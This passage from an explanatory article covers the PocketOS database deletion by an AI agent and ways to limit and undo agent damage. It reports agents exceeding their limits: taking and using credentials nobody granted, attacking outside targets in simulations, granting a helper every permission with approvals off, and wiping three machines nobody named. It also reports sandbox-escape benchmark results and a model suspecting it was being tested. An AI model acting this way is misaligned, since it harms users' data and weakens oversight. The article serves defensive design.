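Crane and Railway disagree about whether anyone could limit the tokens. Crane writes that nobody could, while Abdelwahab says that Railway offered tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and could confine a project token to one environment. These options limit where a token works, but Abdelwahab doesn't describe a way to limit a token to domain settings. A token confined to staging would have protected production, but a token meant for managing production's domains might still have been able to delete production's storage.

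### How much data came back?

Reports differ on how much data PocketOS recovered. Techzine reports that it couldn't fully recover the data from the past few months, which matches the account Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, when he had only a three-month-old backup. But Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes his 27 April announcement that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of it back.

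The recovery was therefore probably complete. Railway has an interest in saying so, but Crane had little reason to exaggerate the recovery, since he had publicly criticized the company and contacted lawyers.

Recovering the data didn't undo the disruption over the weekend. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers no longer had accounts in the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them. PocketOS may also have had to merge two databases, because the recovered one couldn't contain bookings made after Friday.

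Railway now keeps volumes deleted through its API for 48 hours and delays deleting their backups. A reply on its forum, in *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, says the company is also separating backups from volumes so that a deletion can't remove both. Abdelwahab also promises that Railway will reconsider how it presents its token options, since the easiest choice had produced a token with far more access than the work required.

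He writes that the same problem "can't happen moving forward", which is too confident. The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time, and it protects only against deleting a whole volume. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a post on Railway's forum, docrocket-mad asked for help after a command inside a database had deleted its contents. That kind of command leaves the volume in place, so there is no deleted volume to restore.

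### Giving an agent less access

The principle of least privilege would have helped PocketOS most. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended that every program and user have only the access needed for the job, which limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks. They also recommended that a system refuse access unless somebody has granted it, because a list of forbidden actions will always miss some.

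Suppose Omar wants an agent to book a room for his next workshop and update his registration page. He could limit the agent in several ways, but each leaves some risk.

| Type of limit | What Omar allows | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Searching for rooms and booking one | It books the wrong room |
| Time | Access for one hour | It makes a mistake within the hour |
| Environment | Changes to a test copy of the registration page | The change fails on the live page |
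| Read-only default | Reading the client list but not editing it | It reveals a client's address |
| Sandbox | One folder and a connection to one booking site | It sends that site a private file from the folder |
| Spending | 300 euros in total | It wastes 300 euros |

A spending limit has to cover the agent's total spending. If Omar capped each payment at 50 euros instead, 20 mistaken payments could still cost him 1,000 euros. If his account holds 5,000 euros and the agent has a 1% chance of wasting everything it can reach, the 300-euro limit reduces his expected loss from 50 euros to 3. Omar can then let the agent act on weaker evidence because a mistake costs less, even though the agent is no more reliable.

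Time limits are useful because people forget about old tokens. Suppose Omar creates one token a month and leaves them in files on his computer. If they never expire, an agent that searches his files at the end of the year will find 12 that work. If each expires after an hour, a working token exists for only 12 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 0.14% of the time.

Railway's server for AI agents combines several of these limits. The user chooses which projects the agent can reach, the tokens are short-lived and never stored on the user's disk, and the agent gets a fixed set of tools. A permitted tool can still do harm if the agent uses it on the wrong project, although Abdelwahab concludes from the fixed set of tools that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue".

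Narrow permissions also cause interruptions. If Omar forgets to allow something the agent needs, it stops until he comes back to allow it. After a few interruptions, he may grant access to everything, so software should make the narrow option the easiest to choose.

### Written rules and enforced limits

Telling an agent not to do something is easier than preventing it, and it often works. The UK's AI Security Institute placed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations of difficult hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

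That is a thirtyfold reduction, but at the reduced rate, 100,000 runs would still include about 400 attacks. Cutting the connection would stop them all if the agent couldn't get around the block. The real rate is uncertain because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and Astra may behave differently outside a test.

Agents also find credentials that nobody meant them to use, as in the PocketOS case. In one example from OpenAI, a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a data-processing job running. When the job couldn't read its files, Sol searched hidden folders for saved access tokens and copied them to another machine. In a simulation, OpenAI asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

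Newer models are more careful overall, but a company that switches to one still needs to keep its access tokens out of the model's reach. OpenAI had Sol and the newer Astra each continue 54,218 internal tasks in a simulation, and an automated monitor checked for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 73 of Sol's continuations and 34 of Astra's, but it flagged Astra more often for searching for credentials.

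An agent can also give away too much access. In the same simulation, a user wanted a helper that would run every hour and fix failing tests. Astra set one up with every available permission across its chat, code and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions. To prevent this, the software should let an agent pass on only the permissions the user has approved for the helper.

Long-running agents need their permissions removed when each task ends. In September, OpenAI launched dots, agents powered by Astra that stay on and handle one task after another. Dots responded correctly in all 17 cases where OpenAI explicitly changed what they were allowed to do during a task. They did less well when they had to infer from context that the limits had changed between tasks. With five tasks between the first and the last, 8.6% of runs contained a moderate violation, such as carrying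 information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten, 19.7% did. None of the violations was severe, but software that ends access after each task wouldn't depend on the agent noticing the change.

Even enforced limits can fail. On OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, Astra succeeded against 10 of the 22 targets, which include proxies that control outgoing network traffic. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol each succeeded against one. The benchmark measures what Astra can do when given the task, not what it tries in ordinary work. But the results suggest that a sandbox that contains one model may not contain the next, so anything valuable inside it still needs a backup.

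### How often do agents destroy the wrong thing?

OpenAI tests whether a coding agent can finish a task without overwriting a user's changes to the same files. It places these changes where they are likely to get in the agent's way. For earlier models, OpenAI added instructions to be extra careful, but it trained the GPT-5.6 models to preserve users' changes without those instructions.

| OpenAI model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and did the task correctly |
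|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The drop from 0.88 to 0.83 means failures rose from 12% to 17%, an increase of about two-fifths. Sol equals GPT-5.5 in the second column, which gives a better idea of how useful the agents are. The tasks are deliberately difficult, so these failure rates don't apply to everyday work.

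An agent can go beyond a clear instruction. In one case inside OpenAI, a user authorized the agent Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software) by name. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking. It ended programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost, and it stopped after the user objected.

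OpenAI calls this "destructive cleanup" and doesn't say that Sol deleted the machines themselves. A permission limited to the three machines would have prevented the damage, because the system would have rejected any command aimed at the others.

Later models do better on related tests. Astra took no destructive actions in the simulated workplaces described earlier, though with the confirmation policy it disrupted a service in 0.3% of cases, compared with 1.0% for Sol. OpenAI also reports that in a simulation of 50,319 internal tasks, the cheaper GPT-6 Sol received 42 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 66. These tests measure different things from the overwriting test, so they don't show whether the newer models would beat GPT-5.5's 0.88.

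Astra's 34 flags amount to about one in 1,600 tasks. At that rate, a company whose staff gave it 10,000 similar tasks a day could expect about six serious flags daily, and some would involve data that somebody needs back.

### Making an action reversible before it runs

Whether anyone can undo a mistake usually depends on preparation. Omar has several options, and again each has a weakness.

| Preparation | What the agent does | When it fails |
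|---|---|---|
| Preview | Shows the changes before making any | Something changes between the preview and the action |
| Draft | Writes an email but leaves it unsent | Omar sends it without reading it |
| Delayed sending | Leaves the email in the outbox for ten minutes | Nobody notices the mistake in time |
| Soft deletion | Hides a file now and erases it later | Nobody misses the file until it is gone |
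| Snapshot | Saves the current state on the same disk | The whole disk is lost |
| Isolated backup | Saves a copy under another account | The copy is out of date or doesn't work |

The first three keep a mistake from reaching anyone else, so they are the ones to use for messages. Railway extends previews to whole systems with "staged changes," which collect an agent's edits and take effect only when the user deploys them.

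The right delay for a soft deletion depends on how soon people notice that something is missing. Suppose the chance that a mistaken deletion is still unnoticed halves every *h* days. The share that people notice within *w* days is then

1 − 2^(−*w*/*h*)

| What the agent deleted | Time until half of such mistakes are noticed | Noticed within 48 hours | Noticed within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A live booking database | 1 hour | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
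| Records for the monthly accounts | 10 days | 13% | 88% |
| An archive of old photos | 90 days | 2% | 21% |

Railway's 48-hour delay would have been long enough for PocketOS, since Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. It would be little help with an archive that nobody opens until spring. A longer delay uses more storage, and it is a problem when the data needs to be gone, such as a client's medical details that Omar should never have kept.

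In the PocketOS case, Crane complains that Railway's volume backups were really snapshots stored in the same place as the original, so they offered no protection when the volume disappeared. A snapshot is still useful before a risky edit because it is quick to make and restore. An isolated backup has to survive the loss of the original, so the agent's credentials shouldn't allow it to delete the backup.

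Backups also have to be recent. If a company backs up its data once a day and loses it at a random moment, it loses 12 hours of work on average, or 30 minutes if it backs up hourly. It should also practise restoring its backups. More than 30 hours after the deletion, according to Crane, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

### Undoing several steps in reverse

Restoring a snapshot can't undo a task that involves several companies, because no company can restore another's records. The saga method that Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed in 1987 suits such tasks better. When a step fails, the software compensates for the completed steps, starting with the most recent.

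Suppose Omar's agent is moving a workshop to a larger room. It books the new room, cancels the old one and then tries to change the registration page, but the page rejects the change. The agent then undoes its steps in reverse order, first trying to rebook the old room and then cancelling the new one. If somebody else has taken the old room, the agent can stop and keep the new one. If it had cancelled the new room first, Omar could have ended up with no room at all.

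The order of the original steps matters too. Omar's agent also has to email forty clients about the move, which it can't undo. If the other three steps each have a 10% chance of failing and the agent sends the emails first, there is a 27% chance that it will have announced a move it can't complete:

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27

If it sends the emails last, it announces the move only after everything else has worked.

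Kang and colleagues describe two recent systems that apply this method to AI agents. SagaLLM, from Chang and Geng (2025), writes the compensating actions when it plans a task and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS, from Chen and colleagues (2026), repairs faults in cloud services in short batches of actions. It saves the state before each batch and keeps a stack of the actions it has taken. A severity score determines whether to keep a batch or have a separate undo agent reverse it. This limits the damage a failed repair can do only if the score measures the harm. If the score were based on speed, STRATUS would keep a repair that made a website faster but exposed its customers' addresses.

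Kang and colleagues tested a simplified version of SagaLLM's approach alongside their own system, POLAR. The table shows task scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the six AI models they used.

| Business | No safeguard | Simplified SagaLLM | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Shop | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Telecoms | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Both safeguards helped a little with airline tasks, but they lowered the score in the shop by more than two-fifths. The two strongest models did worse in all three businesses with the simplified SagaLLM. Kang and colleagues caution that this version wasn't a validated reproduction of the original. The scores also don't measure how much harm either safeguard prevented.

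### What a restored agent forgets

Undo becomes more complicated when the agent returns to an earlier state. Many systems save checkpoints, which are copies of an agent's memory and progress, so that it can resume after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint changes the agent's memory, but it doesn't recall emails the agent has sent or reverse payments it has made.

Suppose Omar's agent saves a checkpoint at 9:00, pays 600 euros for a room at 9:05 and crashes at 9:06. The restored agent has no record of the payment, so it treats the invoice as unpaid and pays again. A proposed safeguard called ACRFence targets such mistakes.

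The usual protection against duplicate payments is to give each payment a unique number, so the payment service can reject a second request with the same number. This works well for ordinary software, which repeats the same request after a restart. An AI agent may instead write a new request with a new number, which the service would treat as a separate payment. Having the surrounding software derive the number from the invoice is safer, because the number stays the same however often the agent restarts.

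The opposite problem arises when the software restores the files but not the agent's memory. The agent may then rely on a report that it remembers writing but that no longer exists. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, try to solve this by restoring both the environment and the agent's working memory, while keeping a separate record of lessons from the failed attempt. If the agent found that a door was locked, that fact stays in the record. If it picked up a key, that is recorded as part of an earlier attempt, because the agent no longer has the key.

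The system also has to decide when to go back and how far. The agent can ask to go back, but another AI model reviews the request first and also checks the work at intervals. If the reviewing model approves, the system looks for the latest checkpoint that doesn't contain the cause of the failure. For example, if a wrong choice at step 12 ruined a 20-step task, going back to step 11 preserves more work than starting again. Across three benchmarks, the method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points compared with other approaches.

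Yu and colleagues assume that a checkpoint can restore the whole environment, but it can't restore the state of a bank. If Omar's agent goes back to 9:00, it mustn't treat its record of the payment as only a lesson from an abandoned attempt, because the 600 euros are still gone. The software should keep a log of payments, messages and other outside effects that no rollback can change, and the agent should check it before retrying any of them. If the crash came before the log was updated, the agent should ask the bank whether the payment went through.
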